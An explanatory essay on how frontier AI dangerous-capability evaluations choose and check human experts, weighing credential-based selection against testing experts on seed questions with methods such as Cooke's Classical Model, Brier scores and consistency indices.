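# Verifying the competence of human experts in frontier AI assessments

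## What human experts do in frontier AI assessments

Frontier AI assessments test the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers, governments and independent organisations run them to find out what a model can do and how much harm it could help someone cause. Most rely on human experts, such as biologists, chemists and security specialists, to write the questions, check the answers, take the test themselves to provide a human score, and judge work that no computer program can mark reliably. The organisers usually choose these experts by credentials such as a degree, licence, job title, publication record or years of experience. They seldom measure the experts' competence, which is how well each person does the particular task the assessment needs, as shown by results.

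*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or potential impacts, and a benchmark as a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, or help a person do it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the usual subjects: cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, along with manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy. An expert-level benchmark consists of tasks that require specialist knowledge, usually with specialists' scores reported beside the model's. The categories overlap, since a developer can use a virology benchmark from a research paper as evidence when deciding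 whether to release a model.

Both kinds of test need people because the alternatives are poor. A program can check whether code works by running it, but nobody can check a plan for spreading a pathogen by carrying it out, so evaluators rely on an expert's opinion. The danger thresholds also refer to human skill. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety document that accompanies the release), Anthropic puts its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons at the point where a model can replace scarce, world-leading specialists. To apply that threshold, someone has to know what such specialists can do.

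### The roles

A question writer turns knowledge of a field into tasks that a model can attempt. Part of the skill is knowing where real work goes wrong, which people mostly learn by doing the work. The rest is closer to setting an exam. According to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the hard part of writing an open-ended question is giving it a clear correct answer and a marking scheme precise enough for a language model to apply. A skilled experimentalist may never have done either. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) avoids part of this problem because its 149 tasks come from changes that working scientists made to published laboratory protocols.

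An answer-key reviewer checks the answers that the test treats as correct. For *BenchBench-Protocol*, several scientists reviewed each task independently, all with a relevant PhD and at least three years of laboratory experience. Reviewers need broad knowledge and some suspicion of the answer key, because they have to notice when the official answer is wrong or when another laboratory's method would work as well as the writer's. A reviewer with the same training as the writer may well miss the same problems.

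Baseliners take the same test as the model, and their results make up the human baseline. The baseline measures performance under exam conditions, so it depends on time, tools and motivation as well as knowledge. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in AI research, 24 people with directly relevant research experience spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about their task's field before they started. The best human attempt on each task became the expert baseline. AISI uses experts or non-experts depending on the risk, which makes sense because an expert's unaided score is of limited use when the concern is a novice using a chatbot.

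A grader scores open-ended answers, such as a ten-step protocol. The grader has to find the one step that would ruin the experiment in two pages of fluent prose, and apply the same standard to the fortieth answer as to the first. Subject knowledge helps mainly with finding the error. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, three experts scored the same items out of 100, and their averages on one group of items were 62.9, 62.1 and 51.2. The expert with the lowest average may know just as much as the other two but grade more strictly. Language models now do much of the grading, but AISI adjusts its automatic graders against scores from human experts, so the experts' grading habits can carry over into the automatic scores.

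A red teamer searches for ways to make a model misbehave or assist with harm. AISI has domain experts either work through a fixed scenario or start from a broad goal and see how far they can get with the model's help. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that a benchmark covers only the harms its developers thought to list, and that anyone working from that list will miss the others. On this view, red teamers are valuable partly because their backgrounds differ from the developers', and a degree requirement is an odd way to select for that difference.

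Red teamers often grade the model as well. Anthropic's experts rated, on a scale from 0 to 4, how much Mythos 5.1 had helped them. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The third expert may have been right, graded more harshly, or been worse at drawing out what the model knew, and the ratings alone can't show which. The ratings matter because Anthropic's conclusion relies heavily on human judgments from possibly fewer than ten experts, three of them covering chemistry, according to an outside critique, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the same system card, attributes this reliance on judgment to the models' progress, because they keep reaching the top of the formal tests.

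Finally, staff at the organisation that signs the report have to decide what the evidence supports, state its limits, and hold to that judgement while the developer reads the draft. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, let Anthropic review and edit the text, and then signed off on the final version. It also disclosed that its observations relied on API access and some information from the company. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. An organisation that is excellent at building tests can still be poor at judging what rushed results support.

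A single assessment can involve experts in several of these roles. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* combines benchmarks with PhD-level comparison scores, long multi-step tasks, and hands-on probing by the organisation's own scientists. The same credential can get a person selected for any of these roles, but competence in one does not establish competence in another. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes human raters as measurement instruments and warns of gaps in their domain knowledge and consistency. A laboratory would check an instrument on the kind of measurement it was about to make, and experts can likewise be checked on the kind of work they are about to do.

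### Five things that are easy to confuse

Take a virologist whom an evaluator is thinking of hiring. Five different facts about her might all pass for "expertise".

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | A formal or social sign of skill | She has a doctorate and ten years in the laboratory. |
| Competence | How well she does the task the assessment needs, as shown by results | Given 20 protocols with a planted fatal error, she finds the error in 17. |
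| Accuracy | The share of her answers that are right | She gets 70 of 100 test questions right. |
| Calibration | The match between her stated confidence and how often she is right | Of the answers she calls 80% certain, about 80% are right. |
| Inter-rater agreement | How far she and other graders give the same item the same score | She and a colleague give the same mark to 90 of 100 answers. |

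An expert can easily be accurate without being well calibrated, or the reverse. Someone who is right 60% of the time and claims 60% confidence is well calibrated but not very accurate, while a colleague who is right 80% of the time but always claims to be certain is more accurate but overconfident. If a red teamer's hunch may decide whether a model is released, overconfidence could do more damage than a few gaps in knowledge.

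Measures of agreement between graders need to correct for chance. Two graders who each pass 90 of 100 answers and fail the rest would agree on about 82 even if they chose which ones to pass at random, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this: (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). If the graders agree on 90 answers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. So 90% agreement can be fairly unimpressive. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to publish a statistic of this kind whenever people grade the answers. Even a kappa of 1 would not show that the grades are accurate, since two graders who learned from the same faulty answer key will agree on its mistakes.

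### One model, two panels

In a hypothetical case, a developer requires extra safeguards before releasing any model that matches human experts on a virology test. The model scores 45%. The developer hires ten virologists with doctorates, who average 60%. The report describes the model as "below expert level", and the developer releases it without the safeguards.

Suppose the developer had instead hired ten other virologists, with the same degrees, who average 30%. The model's answers are the same as before, but its score is now 15 points above the expert average. The developer therefore reports that the model "exceeds expert level" and applies the safeguards.

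Perhaps the second ten had left lab work for management years earlier, or had five minutes per question where the first ten had twenty. A reader who sees only "ten PhD virologists" can't tell. A confidence interval around the panel's average wouldn't help much, because it shows how far the average might move with more people of the same sort, not whether they were the right sort.

Small differences in a human baseline can change whether a model appears to beat experts. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two expert scores for one biology test, a median of 42% and a consensus of 54%, both from the same 19 scientists. A model scoring 45% would have beaten the median but not the consensus, although every model in that comparison scored below both. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that models surpass human experts at finding errors in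 laboratory protocols, based on a score of 45.1% for the best-known case against 38.4% for humans. Experts who scored seven points higher would have reversed that finding. The choice of panel matters less when the gap is wide. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test where Anthropic's expert average was 0.221, so a panel would have to score more than two and a half times as high to change the result.

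### Which way the errors push

Weak baseliners make a model look more dangerous than it is, because they lower the score it has to beat. McCaslin and colleagues warn that capable people can have the same effect if they have too little time, the wrong tools or no reason to try. A baseline made from the best human attempt, as in *TasteVal*, has the opposite effect, since a model can outdo the typical expert and still fall short of it. A low baseline is partly an error on the safe side, but it can lead to needless restrictions, which presumably hinder legitimate researchers. A threshold that every model passes also soon stops being useful.

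Weak graders can err in both directions, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out. A grader who knows only one way to get a result may reject a plan that would work another way, which makes the model look safer than it is. A grader who can follow the text but misses the step that would fail will pass a broken plan, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic scoring of a test on evading DNA screening may exclude some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not produce a working virus.

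If the same graders score people and models without knowing which is which, a uniformly harsh grader lowers both scores, and the comparison between them stays roughly valid. But harsh grading can change the result when a model's score is compared with a fixed threshold. On one long virology task, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and Anthropic's threshold for notable capability was 0.80, so slightly harsher grading would have put the model below the threshold.

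Faults in the questions also bias results in both directions. A question that the writer believed was hard, but that anyone could answer with a quick search, makes a model seem more dangerous than it is. A wrong answer in the key penalizes correct responses, which can hide a model's real capability and lower the human baseline at the same time.

A weak red teamer usually makes a model look safer by failing to draw out what it can do. Anthropic's science fellows found that they needed their subject knowledge to frame useful queries. But the company also observed that people who know how to challenge the model catch more of its mistakes, while those who don't tend to carry them forward. An unskilled red teamer could therefore also overrate the model by believing a plan that would fail. The signing organisation can then overstate or understate the evidence it receives, and when a developer is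 allowed to edit the text, the pressure is more likely to be towards reassurance.

There are broadly three views on how to establish that the people in these roles are competent. The first is to choose them by credentials. The second is to test them on seed questions, which are questions from their own field whose answers the tester knows or will soon learn, but they do not know. The third is to rely on sound procedures and on accreditation, an outside body's formal confirmation that an organisation is competent to do a kind of assessment. Supporters of these views disagree about how well credentials predict the quality of judgment, how often qualified experts err or disagree in AI evaluations, whether a human baseline measures what experts can do, and whether a good test score carries over to the judgments that matter.

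## The case for choosing experts by their credentials

Hardly anyone who selects experts by their credentials has written down why. The practice is probably partly habit, but there are also decent reasons for it, and several apply most strongly in the dangerous fields where the assessments matter most.

### Why a degree might be enough

Credentials let an evaluator rely on assessments that others have already made. By the time a virologist applies to join a panel, a university has examined her over several years, an employer has observed her lab work, and journal reviewers have scrutinized her papers. The evaluator can confirm most of this in an afternoon, and so can an outsider. A journalist who doubts that the panel held doctorates can ask for the names and call the universities, without seeing the test. If the evaluator had set its own entrance exam, the journalist would also have to judge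 whether the exam was any good.

Testing experts is expensive because their time is expensive. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) spent $336,000 and 7,380 hours of expert time, about $46 an hour, on 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a set of three tasks combining biology with programming, paid biologists $200 per finished task and allowed them up to five hours. A realistic entrance test for that work would take about as long as the work itself, so it would roughly double the cost even if every candidate passed. A ten-minute quiz would be cheap, but it would not measure the ability to do the work.

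In fields with few experts, an exam may not be possible. For the chemical part of its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied on two people with long defensive experience of chemical weapons synthesis. In June, for Claude Mythos 5, it used two "world-leading" plant specialists, one in resistance to the crop disease rice blast and the other in the fungus that causes it. It's hard to see who other than their close colleagues would write and mark an exam for such people, and they have little reason to take one. An evaluator who failed half of a pool of six would also have only three experts left, and might offend the other three.

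Screening applicants by career first also limits how many people see hazardous test questions. A realistic question for a bioweapons panel is itself sensitive. Liu and colleagues left the prompt for one of their tasks, on getting DNA orders past safety screening, out of their paper for this reason. An evaluator who tested a hundred applicants to fill ten places would have shown such a question to ninety people who weren't selected. Developers already restrict access to some models in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations have to apply through a verification programme before they can use Mythos 5.2, the version with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

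But the hazard argument is weaker than it first looks, because a doctorate is evidence of training and only weak evidence of intentions. Thirteen baseliners attempted the screening task, and the only vetting that Liu and colleagues describe is a check of their résumés, although they had also disguised the prompt's purpose, which presumably reduced the risk. An expert with a traceable career does have a known identity and employer, and something to lose. If the worry is misuse, a background check would address it more directly than a degree requirement, and an evaluator could add a skill test.

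Finally, training gives people skills that others lack, such as troubleshooting a viral culture. In chemistry, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 performed at a level that matched the user's expertise, so people who knew more got more out of it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the system card reporting that a team of specialists in phages (viruses that infect bacteria) wrote the highest-rated report in the November 2026 exercise for Mythos 5.2. The win was modest, as no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

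The contrast in the April card is more striking. Anthropic asked biology PhD graduates to construct catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, and none produced a plan without critical shortcomings, while its red-team experts consistently produced plans that they themselves rated as largely feasible. This looks like good evidence for specialist experience over a general doctorate, though some of the gap may be due to the experts rating their own plans generously.

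### Reputation as a safeguard

The fullest written defence of the view comes from outside the dangerous-capability field. *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* is a statement of principles by Forum AI, a company that assembles panels to judge AI answers on politics and breaking news. It argues that a metric is only as good as the people who develop and apply it, so the choice of experts is probably the most consequential decision in an evaluation. It also argues that the typical crowd worker can tell whether an answer is coherent, but not whether an answer about Iranian nuclear negotiations gives each side its best case.

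Forum AI uses no anonymous raters. Its experts have spent decades building public reputations and want to keep them, which should make it harder to pressure them quietly into a convenient verdict. This argument is more about honesty than skill, and I think it is the most interesting one for credentials because no exam can replace that incentive.

An anonymous rater may be easy to pressure, even with a perfect test score. Naming experts could reduce this risk, but frontier developers' system cards tend to describe experts by field and leave out their names, perhaps for the experts' safety.

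The defence has weaknesses. Forum AI sells the panels it recommends, and it offers no measurement to support its claim that its experts reason better than current models about complex political issues. A public reputation can also make people less willing to drop a position they are known for. Still, the defence is stronger for contested political questions than for questions that somebody can test, such as whether a viral culture will grow. A contested political question may have no agreed answer to test anyone against, so judging people by their records is one of the few options left.

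The other organisations in this section choose experts by their credentials without arguing for doing so. Sehwag and colleagues, for example, say only that their experts have "strong credentials in their respective fields".

### What organisers ask for

Liu and colleagues, most of them at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, used one of the more careful versions of current practice. Their tasks were to design DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, to disguise such fragments from screening software, and to write a script for a laboratory robot. Baseliners needed a PhD in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. They also needed at least one year of experience in molecular biology or cloning and at least two years in Python, which the tasks used. These requirements are much better than asking for "a biologist", because each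 corresponds to something the person will have to do.

The team then checked the baseliners' résumés and relied on what they listed to judge competence. To make sure that nobody used AI, however, it both took screenshots through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and compared each submission with answers that models had written.

Sehwag and colleagues, led from the data company Scale AI, recruited one group to write questions and a separate baseline panel to answer them. Among the question writers, 54.5% held doctorates, 34.3% master's degrees and 11.2% bachelor's degrees. The baseline panel was better qualified, with 74.4% holding doctorates, 17.9% master's degrees and 7.7% bachelor's degrees, percentages that would fit a panel of 39 people. Stronger credentials make sense for the panel because its members had to predict published results that the question writers could work from.

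They also matched baseliners to subfields, which addresses a weakness of relying on degrees, since ecologists and immunologists can both hold doctorates in biology. They call the matching rigorous and, to their credit, publish it in a table. The table lists zoology among the specialities of the people who covered quantum physics and high-energy physics, and "digital technologies applied to education" under polymer chemistry. Some participants may have worked in both fields, or the table may contain a clerical error. Either way, readers can't find such entries when a study reports only that baseliners were "matched to their expertise" and doesn't publish the list.

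Anthropic's system cards describe people in broader terms. The table sets them beside the two benchmarks.

| Panel | Who counted as an expert | People | Organised through | Check on skill described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology red team, April 2026 | Virologists, immunologists, synthetic biologists, biosecurity researchers | Over a dozen | Anthropic | None; fields and experience only |
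| Anthropic, plant-disease exercise, June 2026 | PhD-level biologists, some of them specialists | 6 | Frontier Design Group | None; graders scored the teams' plans |
| Anthropic, plant-disease exercise, September 2026 | PhD-level biologists, some of them specialists | 5 | Frontier Design Group | None; graders scored the teams' plans |
| Anthropic, RNA design task, September 2026 | People from the "leading edge" of the US job market for machine learning in biology | 57 | Dyno Therapeutics | Scores on the task itself |
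| Liu and colleagues, baseline | PhD or equivalent, plus experience in cloning and Python | 9 to 13 per task | Upwork (monitoring) | Résumé check |
| Sehwag and colleagues, baseline | Mostly doctorates, matched to subfields | Percentages fit 39 | Scale AI | Matching of fields to tasks |

SecureBio and the UK's AI Security Institute use similarly broad terms, such as "PhD-level" and "domain experts".

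The RNA task is the exception. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, has given it to people since 2018. Anthropic calls them "candidates" from the labour market, which suggests that Dyno has used the task in hiring. Because every participant has a score, Anthropic can set one threshold at the 75th percentile of human performance and another at the best human result, which it can't do with a panel it knows only by job title.

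Credentials also shape the scale on which Anthropic's red teamers rate a model. A score of 1 means help comparable to a junior specialist with one or two years' experience, 3 means a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means a world-leading expert. In April, Anthropic said it would treat a 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, as a meaningful sign that the model might have reached its higher danger threshold. That rule counts every expert's vote equally and relies on each of them knowing what a world-leading expert would have said, which those with less expertise may not know.

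### Experts for hire

Evaluators often recruit experts through an intermediary. Besides Scale AI and Upwork, they use consultancies such as Deloitte, which supplied an outside red team for Mythos 5, and Prolific, an online platform that provides research participants. *MMSci* (2024), a test of graduate-level science questions about figures, used Prolific to recruit 30 people with verified PhDs. Its subject categories fall into 18 broad groups, but the human comparison covered only ten fields because those were the ones in which PhD holders were available.

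Leaving the vetting to a vendor can be a sensible division of labour. The vendor can verify a degree once for many clients, and it may well know which of its people do careful work. But the client usually sees only the profile. A reader of the final report therefore trusts an evaluator, who trusted a vendor, who trusted a university, and the university was certifying that someone could complete a thesis. The vendor also has a commercial reason to describe its people generously.

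The word "expert" covers a wide range of experience in such descriptions. *SciVer* (2025), a test of checking claims in scientific papers, includes an unusually open table of its 18 expert annotators, listing their career stages and numbers of relevant publications. They range from postdoctoral researchers with more than ten publications to a master's student with between one and five. All of them may have been suited to the task, but the table at least lets readers question whether they were.

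### The same degree, very different results

The main objection to choosing experts by their credentials is that two people with the same degree may differ widely at the task. Liu and colleagues' results show how widely. Their twelve baseliners averaged 0.33 out of 1 on designing DNA fragments. The paper also gives each model's percentile among those twelve people, which together with the average nearly determines their individual scores. A model that scored 0.70 beat seven of the twelve, a model that scored 0.76 beat eleven, and one that scored 1.00 also beat eleven. For the average to be 0.33, seven people must have scored about zero, four about 0.75, and one full marks.

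All twelve baseliners on the panel had passed the same résumé check, but none scored near the average. The median baseliner scored roughly zero, so the finding that every model outperformed the median expert means little on this task.

Liu and colleagues attribute the variation to differences in motivation, biological knowledge and coding ability. Despite the two-year Python requirement, several baseliners made programming errors beyond the simple slips, such as wrong indentation, that the team corrected before scoring. The format may also have lowered scores, because biologists normally design fragments by hand or with a dedicated web tool, and here they had to write code. Some of the people who scored zero may be good at designing DNA. That would defend the biologists more than the method used to select them, since the task they were selected for required coding.

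Other evidence for the objection is weaker than it looks. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) recruited five researchers in each of five AI topics, 68% of whom had published on their topic, and asked them which of two research ideas had worked better. The majority vote was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, which is about chance. Taking only the best performer in each topic raised this to 60.0%, but the paper picked the best performers using their results on the same questions. With about nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing at random would be expected to get nearly 70%. The result therefore suggests that the task was hard, but it can't show that anyone on the panel had more skill than anyone else.

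Anthropic's plant-disease exercises also raise doubts about whether a narrower credential is worth paying for. In June, two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with plant specialists. In September, the specialists did marginally better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the strongest general team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group conclude that the model largely closes the gap in expertise. They may be right, but every team had the model, so the exercises can't rule out that the specialists would have had only a small advantage on this task without it. Each exercise had only five or six teams, so luck could also account for much of the difference between June and September.

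A defender of credentials can reply that a doctorate is meant as a minimum requirement, not a way to rank people. Requiring one keeps out those who couldn't understand the question, though the people who qualify will still vary in competence. Liu and colleagues come close to this view when they write that models can match or exceed many members of "a group expected to do well". They also concede that there is no consensus on who counts as an expert, and that other groups would score differently.

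This reply is partly right. A minimum requirement is useful, and it is hard to think of an easier way to make a first cut through a thousand applicants. But if seven of twelve people can meet it and then score about zero, it is too low for that task or tests for the wrong thing. It can also be too high if it excludes a skilled technician who never took a doctorate, which is presumably why Liu and colleagues accepted industry experience. Headlines also tend to omit that the degree was only a minimum. An evaluator who used it that way should report that a model beat people who met the minimum, because "outperforms experts" implies a good deal more.

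The variation also matters more when the panel is small. One weak baseliner among thirteen has limited influence on the average, but if the panel is two chemical weapons specialists, a weak one provides half of the evidence. Evaluators are least able to find a third specialist in fields like this.

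## The case for testing experts on questions with known answers

When seven of twelve biologists with the right résumés score about zero on a task, an obvious remedy is to test people before relying on them. The most developed version of this idea comes from Roger Cooke, a mathematician who has worked since the 1980s on how engineers and governments should use expert opinion when they lack data. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, write that "Validation is the cornerstone of science" and call any method that ignores experts' past performance "performance-blind". Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, complain that pundits and high-level committees ask for trust based on their credentials instead of their record of accurate predictions.

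Evaluators ask experts about things nobody can look up or safely try out, which makes the answers hard to check. Cooke's method adds seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or soon will, and uses experts' results on these to judge how well they would do on the real questions. The method depends on this inference, and Cooke's critics dispute how well seed results predict performance on the real questions.

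Cooke and colleagues also make a good argument about the burden of proof. Averaging ten experts' opinions without testing anybody makes sense only if the experts are equally good, or if the differences in their results are luck, such as a bad day or an unlucky set of questions. Cooke and colleagues call this assumption the Random Expert Hypothesis. An organiser may not notice making it, and can't discover that it is false without collecting results.

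Forecasting researchers reached much the same view by running tournaments. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, of the University of Pennsylvania, led the Good Judgment Project, which asked volunteers to assign probabilities to precisely defined questions and identified the good forecasters once the outcomes were known. *two directions for research on forecasting and decision*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports 500 questions and more than a million forecasts over four years, with the project's best forecasts 35% to 72% more accurate than those of the four rival teams.

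### The Classical Model

Cooke's method is called the Classical Model. Each expert answers every question, seed or real, with three numbers. A biologist asked how many bacterial colonies will grow on a plate might answer 40, 120 and 300. She means that the count has a 5% chance of being below 40, a 50% chance of being below 120, and a 95% chance of being below 300. These numbers are her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, and they divide the possible answers into four bins with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

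The analyst then counts how often the true value fell in each of her bins. If her probabilities are right, about 1 of the true values for 20 seed questions should fall in the lowest bin, 9 in each of the middle two and 1 in the highest. The observed shares, s, will usually differ a little from p, so the analyst checks whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

Colson and Cooke give the example of an expert who states 90% ranges for ten quantities. If each range really has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the expert should expect one true value to fall outside its range. Three or more will fall outside by chance about 7% of the time, four or more about 1% of the time, and five or more about 0.2% of the time.

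The Classical Model uses all four bins, so it also catches people who consistently guess too high or too low. It measures the gap between s and p by their relative information:

I(s, p) = sum over the four bins of s × ln(s / p)

This is zero when the shares match exactly, and an empty bin adds nothing. The analyst multiplies the result by 2N, where N is the number of seed questions. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, 2N·I roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (four bins, minus one because the shares must sum to 1). The expert's calibration score is the p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly by luck. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

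Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions.

| Bin | p | First expert: true values | First expert: s × ln(s / p) | Second expert: true values | Second expert: s × ln(s / p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the 5% quantile | 0.05 | 1 | 0.069 | 3 | 0.538 |
| 5% to 50% | 0.45 | 4 | −0.047 | 2 | −0.162 |
| 50% to 95% | 0.45 | 4 | −0.047 | 2 | −0.162 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.05 | 1 | 0.069 | 3 | 0.538 |
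| I(s, p) | | | 0.044 | | 0.751 |
| 2N·I | | | 0.89 | | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | | | 0.83 | | 0.002 |

The second expert made her ranges far too narrow. She gave each a 90% chance of containing the true value, but six of the ten missed. Three true values fell below her ranges and three above, so she doesn't consistently guess too high or too low, and her middle estimates may be sensible. Her overconfidence would be worrying in a red teamer, because she would presumably also be too sure that a model's plan would work, or that it wouldn't.

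Consistently guessing too low is a different fault that can produce an equally bad score. If nine true values fall in the third bin and one in the fourth, the expert's ranges have caught nine out of ten, as they should. But every true value is above her middle estimate, so her score is about 0.003.

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn against reading much into differences between good calibration scores, and suggest treating any score above roughly 0.05 as good. In their example, two experts give the same ranges for ten questions, but four of one expert's median estimates are exactly right. She scores 0.39 and the other expert scores 0.83, because the method counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the lower bin. The 0.83 is the highest possible score with ten questions, since a perfect score would require half a true value to fall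 in some bins. The chi-square approximation behind these scores is also rough with so few questions.

### Why vagueness doesn't pay

An expert could protect her calibration score by giving very wide ranges. If all ten true values fall inside them, five above her median estimates and five below, she still scores about 0.55, although her answers may be useless. The Classical Model therefore adds an information score, which measures how concentrated her estimates are.

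For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's numbers and the true value, and usually widens it by 10% at each end. For a percentage, the analyst can use 0 to 100. The information score for a question is the sum over the bins of p × ln(p / r), where r is the share of the interval that each bin covers. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 scores about 1.15, while one who answers 10, 50 and 90 scores about 0.04. An expert's overall information score is the average across the questions.

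An expert's weight on the panel is her calibration score times her information score, or zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score when it is scored on the seed questions as if it were a single expert. The cut-off also discourages gaming, because with it an expert maximises her expected score in the long run by stating what she really believes.

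An overconfident expert can't make up for bad calibration by being precise. Colson and Cooke report that information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. If the second expert in the table were three times as informative as the first, her weight would be 0.002 × 3 = 0.006, compared with 0.83 for the first expert, or less than 1% of the total. A cut-off of 0.05 would reduce her weight to zero.

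Colson and Cooke describe a panel of nine specialists who estimated the damage from invasive species in the Great Lakes. The thirteen seed questions covered topics such as commercial fish landings in 2006, for which official reports published figures only after the experts had answered. Although all nine had strong professional qualifications, their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, and the final combination gave weight to only two of them. Its middle estimates were similar to those of an equally weighted panel, but the equally weighted panel's ranges were 34% wider on average.

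Low scores are common. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* reports that only 140 of 530 experts in studies from 2006 to 2019 clear the conventional 5% level. Cooke insists that an expert with zero weight has not been "rejected", because a smaller group may already capture what she had to offer. Experts may still be unhappy to receive zero weight, which is one reason organisers might hesitate to use the method in a field of six people.

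### Yes-or-no questions

The Classical Model works best for quantities. Graders in AI evaluations more often face a yes-or-no question, such as whether a protocol would work, and Hanea and Nane note that the version for such questions has seen little use and needs many more seed questions. The Brier score is simpler. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all the questions, so lower scores are better.

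A grader who gives a protocol a 90% chance of working scores 0.01 if it works and 0.81 if it fails. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A person who guesses on four-option multiple-choice questions and honestly reports 25% confidence averages 0.1875, which *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses as its baseline for language models.

Graders get their best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose a grader believes that a protocol has a 70% chance of working. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100% to sound authoritative, it rises to 0.30, and if she hedges by saying 50%, it is 0.25. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

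A single Brier score mixes knowledge with calibration. An expert who is right 60% of the time and claims 60% confidence scores 0.24. A colleague who is right 80% of the time but always claims to be certain scores 0.20. The overconfident colleague gets the better (lower) score because she knows more. She would have scored 0.16 if she had claimed 80% confidence, so her overconfidence added 0.04 to her score.

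A standard formula splits the Brier score into three parts: Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Reliability, despite its name, is the penalty for poor calibration. Resolution is the credit for telling likely cases from unlikely ones, and uncertainty depends only on how mixed the outcomes were. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of language models predicted success rates on cybersecurity tasks, and the three terms were 0.006, 0.040 and 0.163, giving a Brier score of 0.129. The models' stated probabilities were close to the truth on average, but their resolution was only about a quarter of what perfect foresight would have achieved.

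Evaluators should distinguish overconfidence from an inability to tell a working protocol from a broken one. They can train an overconfident grader or adjust her probabilities afterwards, but no adjustment will help a grader who can't tell the protocols apart.

### Scoring people without an answer key

Often there are no true answers to use. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* observes that a gold standard is seldom available in fields where experts work, and "that's why experts are needed in the first place". It proposes the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, which needs only a person's own judgments. A good judge should respond differently to different cases, and give the same response when the same case comes round again. The index divides the first quality by the lack of the second:

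CWS = variation between cases ÷ variation between repeated judgments of the same case

Suppose a grader marks three protocols out of 10, then marks them again a month later without recognising them. She gives 2, 5 and 9 the first time and 3, 5 and 8 the second. Her index, from an analysis of variance, is the mean square between protocols divided by the mean square within them, which is 18.2 ÷ 0.33, or about 55. A colleague who gives the same protocols 5, 6 and 5, then 7, 4 and 6, gets 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.33. An organiser who knows nothing about protocols can see from this that the colleague is close to marking at random.

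The index can't show that the first grader is right. If she and the rest of her panel give high marks to long answers and low marks to short ones, they will all be discriminating and consistent, so they will all have an excellent index. *Species identification by experts and non-experts* reports a real case of consistency without accuracy, in which 47 people judged pairs of bumblebee images three times each. The experts repeated themselves more reliably than the non-experts did, but the groups did not differ reliably in how often they were consistently correct. In 27% of decisions, people gave the same wrong answer three times.

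Another approach estimates ability from agreement. The analyst first treats the majority answer to each question as correct and calculates how often each person matches it. The analyst then gives more weight to people who matched often, which may change some of the answers, and repeats the process until nothing changes. *A Mathematical Framework for Combining Decisions of Multiple Experts* applies a method of this kind to people who diagnose malaria from images of blood cells. In simulations with nine readers, the combined diagnosis could be more than 95% accurate even when the average reader was below 60%. The paper had to rely on simulations because nobody knew the true labels of the real images.

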